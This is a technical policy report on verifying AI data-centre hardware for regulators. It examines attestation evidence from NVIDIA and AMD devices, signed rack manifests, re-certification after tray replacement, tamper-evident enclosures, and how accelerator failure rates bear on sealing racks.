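If NVIDIA's verification service is slow or unavailable, Intel's combined procedure returns an error and issues no result. Intel offers a local verifier that avoids sending each request to NVIDIA, but it still gets the manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. A rule requiring daily attestation would need to cover cases where the operator's hardware is fine but NVIDIA's servers are down.

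According to the privacy notice for its attestation service, NVIDIA also collects IP addresses and the unique identities of accelerators during checks, and deletes this data when it no longer needs it. Over time, this could give NVIDIA a partial register of accelerators in use. A government might want access to this register, and some operators might prefer not to take part because of it.

NVIDIA already markets regular checks to operators as a convenience. Its Fleet Intelligence service, generally available since May 2026 according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), tests the integrity of accelerators daily or on demand. The service is free, and NVIDIA has published the source code of the monitoring program. The service monitors Hopper accelerators too, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The operator has to install the program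 on each machine, and NVIDIA calls it "opt-in".

### In-band and out-of-band evidence

In-band evidence travels through a machine's main operating system, while out-of-band evidence comes through the separate management controller. Intel's accelerator procedure is in-band because it relies on NVIDIA's driver running on the same server as the accelerator. Whoever controls that server also controls the software that requests the evidence.

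A verifier can get a switch tray's five SPDM reports either in-band or out-of-band. To get one out-of-band, it logs in to the management controller through the controller's own Ethernet port and requests the report through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. The controller then collects the report from the relevant root of trust. The TPM quote is available only in-band, through the two NVLink management ports. A full check of the tray therefore needs access to both management networks.

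NVIDIA documents out-of-band attestation for some of its network hardware too. In *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, the verifier sends a fresh nonce to the management controller of a BlueField network processor and requests particular measurements.

An operator who alters a report in transit invalidates its signature, whichever network carries it. But someone who controls the route can block a request or pass it to a different device that is in good order. With in-band evidence, either the operator or a customer with full control of a rented server could do this. In-band evidence also requires the server's operating system to be running, and an inspector might have to ask the customer to run a program on it.

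Out-of-band collection mostly removes the customer from the process. The inspector could query a tray without installing anything on the customer's machine, even if that machine's operating system had crashed. The operator is still involved because it runs the management network and issues the passwords. The management controller's firmware could also have been altered, so the check should include the controller's own report.

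With NVIDIA's switch commands, the verifier can supply a nonce, but if it doesn't, the tray's management controller generates one. An inspector should always supply the nonce, because otherwise the inspector couldn't tell a new report from one the operator had saved earlier.

Even a fresh nonce doesn't prove that the response came from the tray in front of the inspector. An operator could forward the challenge to a genuine tray in another building and return its signed report within moments. Plugging a laptop directly into the tray's management port would make this harder, though a modified controller might still forward the challenge. Besides the signed report, the inspector would also need a physical examination of the tray or a reason to trust the connection to it.

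### What AMD documents for Helios

AMD has said little publicly about attestation on Helios. AMD (2026) lists "device-level DICE identity and attestation" and "runtime attestation" among the rack's security features, along with memory and link encryption. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a standard way for a device to derive its identity keys from a built-in secret and a hash of its early start-up firmware. If someone changes that firmware, the device derives different keys and can no longer prove its original identity.

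Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* reports that the MI455X accelerator also has a root of trust in silicon, support for SPDM and a trusted execution environment. NVIDIA uses the same kinds of components, so Helios may well be able to produce similar evidence. But AMD's brief doesn't list what the accelerator measures or where a verifier can find reference values. An outsider would need both pieces of information to check an MI455X without AMD's help.

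AMD has been more specific about other products. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes the measurements and CoRIM reference files for the MA35D, a video-processing card. AMD also has a public certificate service for its EPYC server processors, which IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* documents, and a detailed guide, *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV*. The guide is for the EPYC 9004 series, which is older than the processors in Helios, but it shows that AMD can support outside verifiers.

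The rest of a Helios rack may vary with the company that builds it. AMD's rack-management software collects power, temperature and health data from all 24 trays through Redfish, the interface that NVIDIA's switch trays use for attestation. AMD doesn't mention attestation evidence in its description of the software. A regulator would have to ask each builder about the management controllers and switch trays.

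### What a valid result leaves open

A valid attestation result shows that a genuine device with known firmware answered a recent challenge, but not where the device is. NVIDIA's list of possible entries in an accelerator's result doesn't include location. NVIDIA has developed an optional tool that estimates which country an accelerator is in by combining attestation data with the round-trip time of signals to NVIDIA's servers, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which cites Reuters. The attestation identifies the accelerator, and the delay roughly indicates its distance from the servers.

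The result has no entry for the owner or the user either. NVIDIA could look up the first buyer of an accelerator in its sales records, but the buyer may have since resold or rented it out. A sanctioned company could use a cloud provider's accelerators without changing anything the accelerators measure about themselves.

A valid attestation result does not show what work an accelerator is doing. The measurements cover firmware, hardware and settings, so they would be the same whether it was training a large model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle. A confidential virtual machine can provide evidence about the software it runs, but the operator has to choose to run the work inside one and share that evidence with the regulator.

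The hardest problem for a rule about racks is that a device's attestation result omits the equipment next to it. An accelerator's result has an optional entry for its connections to NVSwitch chips, which might help to show which accelerators share a network, but it can't reveal a separate server that never answers a challenge. Suppose an operator has 80 racks and installs NVIDIA's monitoring program on only 60. Every accelerator in those 60 could pass every day, and the results would contain no sign of the other 20. To find those, a regulator would need a list from another source, such as the factory's shipping records.

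## How could separate device proofs become one proof about the whole rack?

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is the closest existing product to a rack that a verifier could check as a whole. Its 72 accelerators and 36 host processors can work inside one trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator can't read. But NVIDIA hasn't published a way to get a single signed statement covering everything in the rack, and two of its engineers describe part of that task as an open problem for the industry.

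### What the Vera Rubin rack protects

NVIDIA's technical article on the platform describes encryption between host processors and accelerators, between accelerators over NVLink, and on connections to devices such as network cards. A probe attached to the cables at the back of the rack would record only encrypted data. NVIDIA calls the result a "unified security domain" on its product page and says it covers all the accelerators, host processors and the links between them.

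Earlier products protected smaller groups of accelerators. NVIDIA originally treated NVLink and its switches as untrusted, so accelerators had to encrypt data before sending it and decrypt it on arrival, which could slow the work. Blackwell servers added NVLink encryption for groups of up to eight, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. NVIDIA lists no confidential-computing support for the Grace host processor in Blackwell NVL72 racks, so the racks already in use can't form the same rack-wide environment.

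These measures are mainly meant to stop a cloud company from reading its customers' models and data. A regulator may distrust both the customer and the cloud company, and wants to know how much hardware is in the rack. Encrypting every bus only hides the data on those links and doesn't show how many accelerators the rack contains, although VentureBeat wrote that it turns racks into "cryptographically attested assets".

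According to NVIDIA's article, a Vera Rubin customer can check the host processors, accelerators, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against known good values, but the list doesn't mention the NVLink switches. A switch that only forwards encrypted data can't read it, so omitting the switches may be reasonable if secrecy is the only concern. But NVIDIA also advertises that these switches can add up numbers from many accelerators as the data passes through, which speeds up training. A switch would normally have to decrypt the data to do this, and then it would need checking too. The article doesn't explain whether the feature works when encryption is on. A regulator would want evidence from the switches in any case, because they determine which accelerators can work together.

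Published support for the rack also lags behind the announcement. One edition of NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers protected software containers, lists individual accelerator cards and HGX servers but no NVL72. NVIDIA's index of attestation tools includes a verifier for servers with several accelerators but none for a rack. The performance figures come from servers too. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed, and its tests on a Blackwell Ultra server showed throughput losses of 1% to 7.5%, depending on the load.

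In June, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) gave a conference talk about attesting dozens of accelerators, host processors and switches as one system. According to the abstract, they would present NVIDIA's method for confidential computing across several computers. A rack needs such a method because each of its 18 compute trays is a separate computer, whereas a server with eight accelerators is a single computer.

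The abstract also lists unsolved problems. Companies implement attestation inconsistently, and the standards for attestation policy have gaps. Binding separate components together is also hard, because the method must prevent relay attacks, in which a device forwards the challenge to a genuine device elsewhere, and substitution attacks, in which someone swaps one part for another. Customers also have difficulty validating attestation results. VentureBeat reports that 84% of respondents had this problem in a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC.

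### Lead devices and signed parts lists

RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the internet standards body IETF, describes a general architecture for remote attestation. It uses the term "composite device" for a machine whose parts each produce their own evidence. Its example is a large network router with many slots. Only the main slot, which the RFC calls the lead attester, can communicate with the verifier, so it collects the other slots' evidence, adds its own and sends everything together.

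Some existing systems already combine proofs from several devices within a rack or server. In an NVIDIA switch tray, the management controller can collect signed reports from the roots of trust on the tray's components. Intel's "composite attestation" checks a host processor and accelerators together, and the accelerator part returns one overall result along with details for each device. A rack would need another layer, in which one device gathers evidence from all 27 trays. The leader switch tray might be a good choice, since it already runs the controller for the NVLink network.

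The lead device can't alter a report that keeps its original signature, but it can leave reports out. A verifier that received 68 valid accelerator reports couldn't detect that four were missing unless it already had the expected count of 72.

A parts list signed at the factory would supply that number. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that sets the standard for the TPM security chip, has a format for such lists called a platform certificate. The manufacturer signs a statement that links a particular computer's TPM to its components and gives their makers, models and serial numbers. A later "delta" certificate can record components added, changed or removed.

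A rack manifest would do the same for a whole cabinet. If it listed each device's public key, the verifier could send each device a challenge that only a device with the matching private key could sign. Serial numbers alone would not be enough, because altered software could report any serial number the operator wanted.

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* resembles a manifest in some ways. It has entries for the driver version, the operating system and the service that releases encryption keys, and it names the party responsible for each. But people fill it in by hand to describe one protected deployment, and a regulator would need a signed inventory that a computer could check against the hardware.

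### What a rack proof has to establish

A government relying on a rack proof would need to know that every listed part is present, no unlisted accelerator is attached, the parts are physically together, and the evidence is fresh. Current products support some of these claims much better than others.

Checking that the listed parts are present is the easiest. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a tool that already does something similar for Hopper servers:

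1. The tool counts the accelerators and NVSwitch chips.
2. It confirms that each one is set up for confidential computing.
3. It attests the accelerators and then the switch chips.
4. It checks that they are connected in the expected configuration.
5. It sets the accelerators to "ready" and reports the results.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes a tool that checks eight accelerators and four switch chips and produces one table of results. A regulator with a manifest of the devices in an NVL72 could write a similar tool to challenge each of them. Each device can already produce its own proof, so the regulator would mainly need the manifest and access to the right networks.

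Unlisted accelerators are harder to rule out. In NVIDIA's example, the tool gets its information about each accelerator from the driver on the server being checked, so an operator who altered the server's software might be able to leave an accelerator out of the count.

The wiring of an NVL72 could provide a better test, since no switch chip has a spare port. Every switch chip could sign a list of the devices connected to its ports, and every accelerator could sign a list of the switch chips it can reach. If all the lists matched the manifest, no port would be left for a hidden accelerator. NVIDIA already has part of this in the optional entry for switch connections in an accelerator's attestation result. But the test would cover only NVLink, so a hidden accelerator could still exchange data with the rack over the slower scale-out network.

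Current products offer the least support for the claim that the parts are physically together. An operator could spread 72 genuine accelerators over several buildings and relay each challenge to the right one. Timing the responses might not reveal this, because light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a device's signing time varies by even one millisecond, the variation could hide a round trip to a building 100 kilometres away. Useful timing would require a much faster exchange, built into the hardware for this purpose.

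NVLink encryption might help, because two accelerators have to agree on keys before they can exchange encrypted data. If each signed the other's identity, the verifier would know that they shared a network. The copper cables in an NVL72 can carry signals this fast only a couple of metres, so the accelerators would probably be in the same rack. This wouldn't prove it, since a determined operator could extend the links with optical equipment.

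A verifier can check that a single device's report is fresh, because the signed report includes the verifier's nonce. For a whole rack, the timing of the checks matters as well. NVIDIA calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event", and a Vera Rubin customer can use cached results. That suits a customer who wants to check a machine before sending it a secret. But a tray that passed a check on Monday could be in another building by Tuesday, so a regulator would want repeated checks at times the operator couldn't predict.

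The regulator should also challenge all the devices within a few minutes of each other. Otherwise it would know that each device had been present at some point, but not that they had all been present at once. NVIDIA's server tool can load evidence from a user-provided file. A regulator would have to reject such a file unless the reports in it contained the regulator's own recent nonce.

### Replacing one tray

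Repairs are a good test of these ideas. Suppose a Vera Rubin NVL72 has a manifest listing 72 accelerators, and one of the four accelerators in tray 7 fails. The operator replaces the whole tray. No vendor is known to offer a procedure for re-certifying the rack afterwards, but it could work like this:

| Stage | Which accelerators answer | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | All 72 on the manifest | The assembler signed the original manifest at delivery. |
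| One accelerator fails | 71 on the manifest | The operator signs a repair notice for tray 7. |
| Tray 7 is out | 68 on the manifest | Nobody signs anything new, and the notice stays open. |
| The new tray is in | 68 on the manifest and four new ones | The operator signs a list of the changes, and NVIDIA confirms that it supplied the four new accelerators as replacements. |
| Re-certification | All 72 on the new manifest | The verifier signs the new manifest, which includes a hash of the old one. |
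| The old tray reaches the repair depot | The three working accelerators from the old tray | The depot signs for all four, and the regulator closes the repair notice. |

While the tray is out, the verifier gets no answer from four accelerators and two host processors. Each of the rack's 36 switch chips also has four idle ports. A power failure in the tray or a theft would look much the same. The repair notice is an innocent explanation, but it isn't independent evidence because the operator wrote it.

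Once the new tray is in, all 72 accelerators can pass their individual checks because they are genuine and have approved firmware. Only a comparison with the manifest shows that four of them are new. If the verifier skipped that comparison, an operator could gradually replace every tray in the rack without anyone noticing.

Re-certifying the rack doesn't show what happened to the tray that was replaced. An operator could report a fault, receive a new tray and keep the old one. The rack's up-to-date manifest would list 72 accelerators, and the operator would have three more working accelerators elsewhere. At 8-bit precision, those three have about as much computing power as 26 H100s, well above the 16-H100 monitoring threshold in the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues.

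An honest repair therefore differs from a removal in what happens to the old tray. The regulator should keep the repair notice open until the depot has received all four accelerators, and investigate if they don't arrive by a deadline. The depot can challenge the three working accelerators to sign. The broken one may not be able to, so someone would have to identify it physically. Any accelerator that the depot fixes and sends to another customer should go on the manifest of its new rack. A central register could then flag any accelerator that appeared on two manifests at once.

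The rack should be allowed to keep running in the meantime. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), large AI systems have almost no spare capacity, and one bad attestation signal could cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. A rule that shut down every incomplete rack would punish operators for ordinary faults. If each of the roughly 560 racks in a 100-megawatt data centre needed one new tray a year, the site would replace about 11 trays a week, so most of the paperwork would have to be automated.

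Some repairs, such as the Hopper memory repair that older drivers don't recognise, change an accelerator's measurements without replacing the accelerator. NVIDIA advises upgrading the driver in that case. A manifest should therefore identify devices by their keys and leave the approved measurements in a separate file, so that a repair like this doesn't require changing the manifest.

### How much the proof depends on the vendor

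A rack proof built from these reports would depend heavily on NVIDIA. NVIDIA installs a signing key in each switch tray's TPM before delivery. NVIDIA's root authority certifies an authority at its headquarters, which certifies one at the manufacturing facility, which certifies the key. NVIDIA also signs the files of approved firmware values, using a separate three-level chain described in its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

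Someone who stole a certificate authority's key could write software that passed for a genuine device. With a stolen key for accelerators, an operator could fill a register with accelerators that didn't exist, or use software to answer attestation requests in place of real ones it had moved to a secret site. A government with legal power over NVIDIA might be able to order the company to help it do the same. Other governments would know this and might reject the evidence even if nobody had ever forged any.

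The regulator could reduce this risk by recording every device's public key in the rack's manifest when the rack is new. A certificate forged later would have a different key, which wouldn't match the manifest. The operator would then have to cheat at the first registration or during a repair, when new keys are added, so physical inspections would be most useful then.

Registering keys doesn't help with closed firmware. A matching hash shows that a device is running the file NVIDIA approved, but it doesn't show what that file does. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash nobody can interpret offers no protection if a state forces a cloud provider to install a compromised version of its software. It suggests that an independent auditor could review each vendor's software once on behalf of all customers. Alternatively, companies could publish the software in an open repository, with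 a public log that prevents anyone from secretly changing old entries.

If NVIDIA's firmware were recorded in a log like this, outsiders could see whether the company had approved an unusual version for one customer. Somebody would still have to inspect that version, and the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that a log can't guarantee anyone will. The group also points out that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. When they do, the operator and the vendor are the same company, so the vendor's signature isn't an independent check on the operator.

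### Adding cameras and access logs

Device reports can't show who opened a rack or where a tray went. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposed combining these reports with physical evidence from the building. The proposal would extend existing attestation to an entire data centre and add tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could access, along with access controls they could verify. The operator could then prove how the centre was set up and what was happening in it, ideally without revealing secrets such as a model's weights.

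In the case of tray 7, the door log would show that a technician had entered, the camera would show the tray leaving the rack, and the attestation records would show that its devices stopped attesting at the same time. To hide a removal, the operator would have to falsify all three consistently. Cameras would also provide some of the missing evidence that the parts of a rack are together. They could show that nobody had moved a tray since its last inspection, though they couldn't identify an accelerator inside a closed tray.

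Aarne thinks the system would have commercial benefits, such as increasing customers' trust, letting AI companies show regulators that they were meeting security requirements, and making it safer to deploy models abroad. But the protocols and the physical security technology still need research and development. They also need precise standards, because a government has to specify what it is requiring or agreeing to.

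### Checking the work instead of the hardware

A rival design tries to avoid relying on the vendor's keys. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers an agreement between hostile governments such as the United States and China. The paper assumes that neither side will trust a complex chip that the other could have influenced. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon. This is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

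The design therefore treats the AI hardware as untrusted and records the traffic going in and out of it:

1. Network taps on the cables compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the original data, or keeps the ability to reproduce it exactly.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator enters that data into an isolated group of computers inside its own facility. Some of these computers belong to the operator's side and some to the verifier's.
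5. Both sides' computers repeat the AI work that the operator says it did, check that it produces the recorded output, and look for violations of the agreement. They release a result only if they agree.

The operator fails the check outright if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match the hash. If the repeated work gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate.

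The only parts both governments need to inspect and trust are simple ones without digital logic. An optical splitter, for example, copies a signal by joining two glass fibres, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The operator uses splitters to see everything the verifier's devices send out and confirm that they aren't leaking its secrets.

Random checks can be effective even if they cover only a small part of the work. If 500 forbidden jobs are hidden among the records and the verifier examines a random 1% of them, the chance that it misses all 500 is less than 1%. Cankaya argues that this is enough to deter a government that wants to keep its cheating secret, because one discovery would expose it.

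This approach makes the rack manifest less important, because replacing a tray wouldn't matter much as long as the operator could still account for the traffic. But the rack could still be a useful unit. Cankaya would tap the ordinary network connections that carry requests and answers, because the internal networks between accelerators are much faster, more sensitive to delay and more expensive to tap. The equipment behind each set of taps must have no other way to communicate with the outside. The two sides would negotiate how much equipment to put behind each set of taps, which could be one rack or several.

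The taps wouldn't directly show how many accelerators were behind them. Cankaya includes other defences against hidden work, such as challenges that test what is in the accelerators' memory and an accounting of how the hardware's time is used. But none of these would find a rack in an undeclared building, so a government would still need the factory register.

The system's main advantage over attestation is that it could be added to existing hardware. Cankaya aims for deployment within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. These are targets from a draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes, and some of the hardest parts are unfinished. For example, the operator would need to be able to explain nearly all the traffic leaving its servers, including routine management traffic unrelated to AI.

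The design also depends on physical security to ensure that the taps are on the right cables and that there are no other cables. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards, because seals alone are unlikely to stop a highly capable adversary in the near future.

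## Can a rack be sealed against tampering and still be repaired?

A regulator could seal a rack today well enough to discover later that someone had opened it. Keeping the rack closed is harder, because the parts inside break. At the failure rates Meta has reported for its own clusters, at most about one rack in ten would get through a year without a faulty accelerator, and replacing it would break the seal. Two designs would work. One seals each tray separately, so that technicians can swap trays without opening any seal. The other includes enough spare accelerators that the rack rarely needs opening, so an inspector can be present each time.

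A rack still needs a seal even if it produces signed reports. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable state attackers, points out that researchers have published physical attacks on trusted execution environments and that commercial vendors don't promise to resist them. An operator may have a rack to itself for years, which is plenty of time to try such an attack.

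### Kinds of enclosure

A passive seal is a tag, a wire loop or a film that nobody can remove and put back without leaving marks. It needs no power, but it has no effect until an inspector looks at it. Petrie and Aarne mention that intruders can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but probably couldn't do so on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. Round-the-clock cameras, which most data centres already have, would make large-scale tampering even harder.

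A conductive mesh can detect an intrusion as it happens. A long, thin conductor zigzags through the enclosure's walls, and a circuit continuously measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills or cuts through a wall. Another method fills the enclosure with radio signals and monitors changes in how they reflect, though the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite has so far been tested only with metal probes. Continuous sensing needs a battery to keep working when the rack is unplugged.

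The enclosure can also be the source of a secret key, an approach that works without a battery. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations in an object. If the object is the mesh in the wall, a circuit measures it at start-up and calculates the key from the result. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer produce the right key. Without that key, the hardware cannot sign attestation reports or decrypt its data.

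Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors. They add that the hardware must be unable to run without the key. If the key only decrypts the accelerator's firmware, one leaked copy of that firmware could make every disabled accelerator work again.

When a tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion, the mildest response is to erase the keys. To disable the chip permanently, Petrie and Aarne suggest a capacitor that sends a destructive voltage through it, one-time switches in the silicon, or a small charge of material that burns very hot. A manufacturer could add the capacitor to an existing design, but the switches would have to be designed into the chip from the start.

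### Which purposes need a response?

Evidence of tampering is enough when the operator would cheat only if it expected to get away with it. A regulator who wants to confirm that no accelerators have left a rack, or that records of past training are genuine, can rely on passive seals and regular inspections. The main drawback is delay, since an operator inspected every three months could use altered hardware for up to three months before anyone found out.

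Protecting secrets requires a response to tampering as it happens, because an inspector who later finds a broken seal can't undo the theft of a model. Erasing the keys before an intruder reaches them protects the model, and the accelerators can return to service after an investigation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate if it stops.

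Enforcing a promise about future use requires the strongest response to tampering, which is to disable the accelerators. A broken seal won't deter an operator that has openly abandoned an agreement, and erasing the keys may not stop it either, since the chips can still calculate. The same applies to a rack that a buyer has smuggled into a country that inspectors can't enter.

A tamper response that destroys a whole rack would be expensive to trigger by accident. A GB200 NVL72 cost a large cloud company about $3.1 million in 2025 (Patel and Nishball, 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*). If one rack in a thousand had a false alarm each year, a site with 560 racks would destroy one about every two years. Operators would also worry that an attacker could set off the response deliberately.

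Both problems are reasons to begin with tamper evidence, as the development plan proposed by Petrie and Aarne does. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, with deployment in one to three years.

### How large should the enclosure be?

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy. A box around a rack doesn't have to fit any particular chip closely, so its designers need less help from the chip's manufacturer. It could follow the standard dimensions of NVIDIA's rack format and might then fit several generations of hardware. They estimate that accelerators with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones from frontier AI development.

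The disadvantages also grow with size. A larger enclosure contains more parts that can fail, so someone has to open it more often. It has more surface where a designer might leave a weak spot, and an attacker who gets through once reaches everything inside. By the 8-bit figures used earlier, the attacker would get the equivalent of about 35 H100s from a sealed tray of four Rubin accelerators, and about 640 from a sealed rack of 72.

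By contrast, the manufacturer can fit an enclosure around a single chip before the chip enters the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need advanced laboratory equipment to alter the logic inside. Petrie and Aarne favour more than one layer of enclosure. A locked or sealed rack makes it harder to bring that equipment near the chip, even if the rack's seal isn't very strong.

### Coolant, power and cables

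A sealed rack still needs openings in its walls to let heat out. Each Blackwell accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so 72 of them can produce about 86 kilowatts.

Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to liquid-cool a sealed tray or rack. The pipes can pass through the enclosure wall, with a barrier in each that lets liquid through but would obstruct a tool. Or the coolant inside can circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger in the wall. The closed loop leaves no open channel into the enclosure, and the operator could service the building's side without touching the seal. But any pump that failed or joint that leaked on the inner side would be another reason to open the rack.

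Power cables raise a different problem, because changes in the current can reveal something about the work inside. Thiergart and colleagues would require dedicated power conditioning in rooms that hold protected models to prevent this kind of analysis. But a regulator might want to monitor power use, which Petrie and Aarne list among the measurements that are difficult to falsify without physical changes. The regulator could use a meter outside the wall to check whether a supposedly idle rack was idle.

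The data cables include the scale-out links and several management networks. A designer could route them all through one panel with a fixed number of ports, which an inspector could check for additions. The panel would also be a natural place to limit outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that caps the flow of data out of the areas where protected models run, so that stealing a whole model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

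### How often do accelerators fail?

If each accelerator has a probability *p* of needing replacement during a year, and failures are independent, the chance that all 72 in a rack last the year is (1 − *p*)^72. That is about 48% if *p* is 1%, and about 0.1% if *p* is 9%. The case for a permanently sealed rack therefore depends heavily on the replacement rate, which doesn't appear to be public for the NVL72.

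Operators know how often they swap hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which describes how Meta added AMD accelerators to its data centres, lists the hardware-swap rate among the measures Meta tracks for both its AMD and NVIDIA fleets. A regulator could require operators to disclose that rate before any seal is designed.

The public evidence on the NVL72 is less precise. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that the copper backplane was unreliable even after extensive testing before use, and that the tools for diagnosing its faults were inadequate. They wrote that nobody had yet completed a very large training run on these racks. According to Lockwood's *GTC 2026 recap* (2026), OpenAI has since done so with at least one model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The racks have evidently become dependable enough for training, but that doesn't show how many parts OpenAI's suppliers replaced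 along the way.

The 9% figure comes from older hardware, the roughly 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. Lockwood reports that faulty accelerators interrupted the training 148 times in 54 days, and faults in their memory another 72 times. If each interruption had led to a replacement, Meta would have replaced about 9% of its accelerators a year at that rate.

Meta's more recent figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 accelerators. Memory in the accelerators caused 23% of the interruptions and faulty computation 7%. Assuming eight accelerators per server, all the causes inside the accelerator together give an annual interruption rate of about 3.3% per accelerator. This excludes a category for faults in devices on the servers' internal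 PCIe connections, which combines accelerators with storage drives. Including the whole category would raise the rate to about 5%.

Interruption counts are a poor measure of how often hardware needs replacing, since restarting a server often fixes the problem. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, NVIDIA accelerators first sold in 2017. Of 58 incidents, eight required a new device: five processors, two network cards and one accelerator. Replacing one of 128 accelerators in a year works out to 0.8%, but a single failure is too few to establish a rate.

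The number of interruptions can also understate the number of repairs. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of Meta's improvement to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". If Meta removes a GPU before it stops a job, the GPU causes no interruption but may still need replacing.

A failure rate of about 3% a year is a reasonable working figure for accelerators until someone publishes a measured one, but a rack has other parts that can fail. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If the lower rate applied to compute trays, a rack with 18 of them would have about a 1% chance of going a year without a failure.

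### How many spares would keep a rack closed?

An operator could leave broken accelerators in place and use spares already inside the rack. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain extra memory to replace regions that wear out. An NVL72 has no ports for a 73rd accelerator, so some of its 72 would have to be set aside as spares.

The number of failures in a year follows a binomial distribution. The table shows the smallest number of spares that gives at least a 95% chance of covering them all.

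| Accelerators failing each year | Chance that all 72 last the year | Spares for a 95% chance | Accelerators left for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 2 | 70 |
| 3% | 11% | 5 | 67 |
| 6% | 1% | 8 | 64 |
| 9% | 0.1% | 11 | 61 |

At a 3% failure rate, an operator needs five spares in a rack of 72 accelerators, which adds about 7% to the cost of each of the 67 in use. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators might accept an extra 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if the scheme has high-level support. Five spares would therefore cost slightly more than their guess for an ordinary regulation. Keeping the rack closed for five years at the same failure rate would take 15 spares, about a fifth of its accelerators.

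These figures assume software can drop one accelerator and keep using the other three in its tray. NVIDIA's published settings for groups of 72, 68 and 64 accelerators suggest operators may prefer to remove whole trays. The rack would then need four spare trays for a 95% chance of lasting a year at a 3% failure rate, which would leave 56 accelerators for work. The calculation also leaves out switches, host processors, cables and cooling. It assumes failures are independent, but a bad batch of memory could use up all of a rack's spares in a month.

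Google has made spares work at a larger scale. Petrie and Aarne thought spares would be harder to use in the grid-like network of Google's accelerators, called TPUs, than in an NVL72, because one failed device disrupts the routes around it. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes how optical switches avoid this problem by letting the scheduling software assemble a system from blocks of 64 accelerators anywhere in the machine. Ironwood, a recent generation, can run four large jobs of 32 blocks each and still have 16 blocks available as substitutes.

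Sealed racks could work the same way, with whole racks as the spares. Google's 16 spare blocks are 11% of the total, so this isn't cheaper than putting five spares in every rack. But spare racks cover a failed switch or pump as well as a failed accelerator.

### Repairing a sealed system

Spares postpone repairs, but someone eventually has to make them. The alternatives differ considerably at a site with 560 racks, where a 3% failure rate means about 1,200 accelerators fail each year.

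| Arrangement | Work in a typical year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed racks without spares | About 1,200 openings, each to replace one accelerator | Inspectors would have to attend about 23 openings a week. |
| Sealed racks with five spares | About 200 openings, each to replace six accelerators | About 7% of the accelerators are idle when the rack is new. |
| Sealed trays in unsealed racks | About 1,200 tray swaps, with no seals opened on site | The cables between trays are exposed, and there are many more seals to check. |

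The estimate of 200 openings a year is for an operator who waits to open a rack until it has used all its spares and then lost one more accelerator. At a 3% annual failure rate, that takes an average of 2.8 years. A small team of inspectors could manage four openings a week, especially since the operator can schedule them.

A supervised opening could follow these steps:

1. The inspector examines the seal and checks the rack's latest attestation results before anyone touches it.
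2. The operator shuts the rack down and puts any tamper response into a maintenance state, which should require approval from both the operator and the inspector.
3. Technicians replace the failed parts while the inspector records what goes in and what comes out.
4. The technicians test the cooling system for leaks.
5. The inspector fits and records a new seal, and the verifier re-certifies the rack with its new parts.

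The maintenance state is the most sensitive part of the design, because anyone who can switch off the tamper response can open the rack without consequences. Attackers would therefore have reason to steal that permission. An enclosure that derives its key from a mesh avoids this problem, since opening it destroys the key even if the opening was approved. But technicians then have to install a new panel and the regulator has to register a new key, which makes every repair slower and more expensive.

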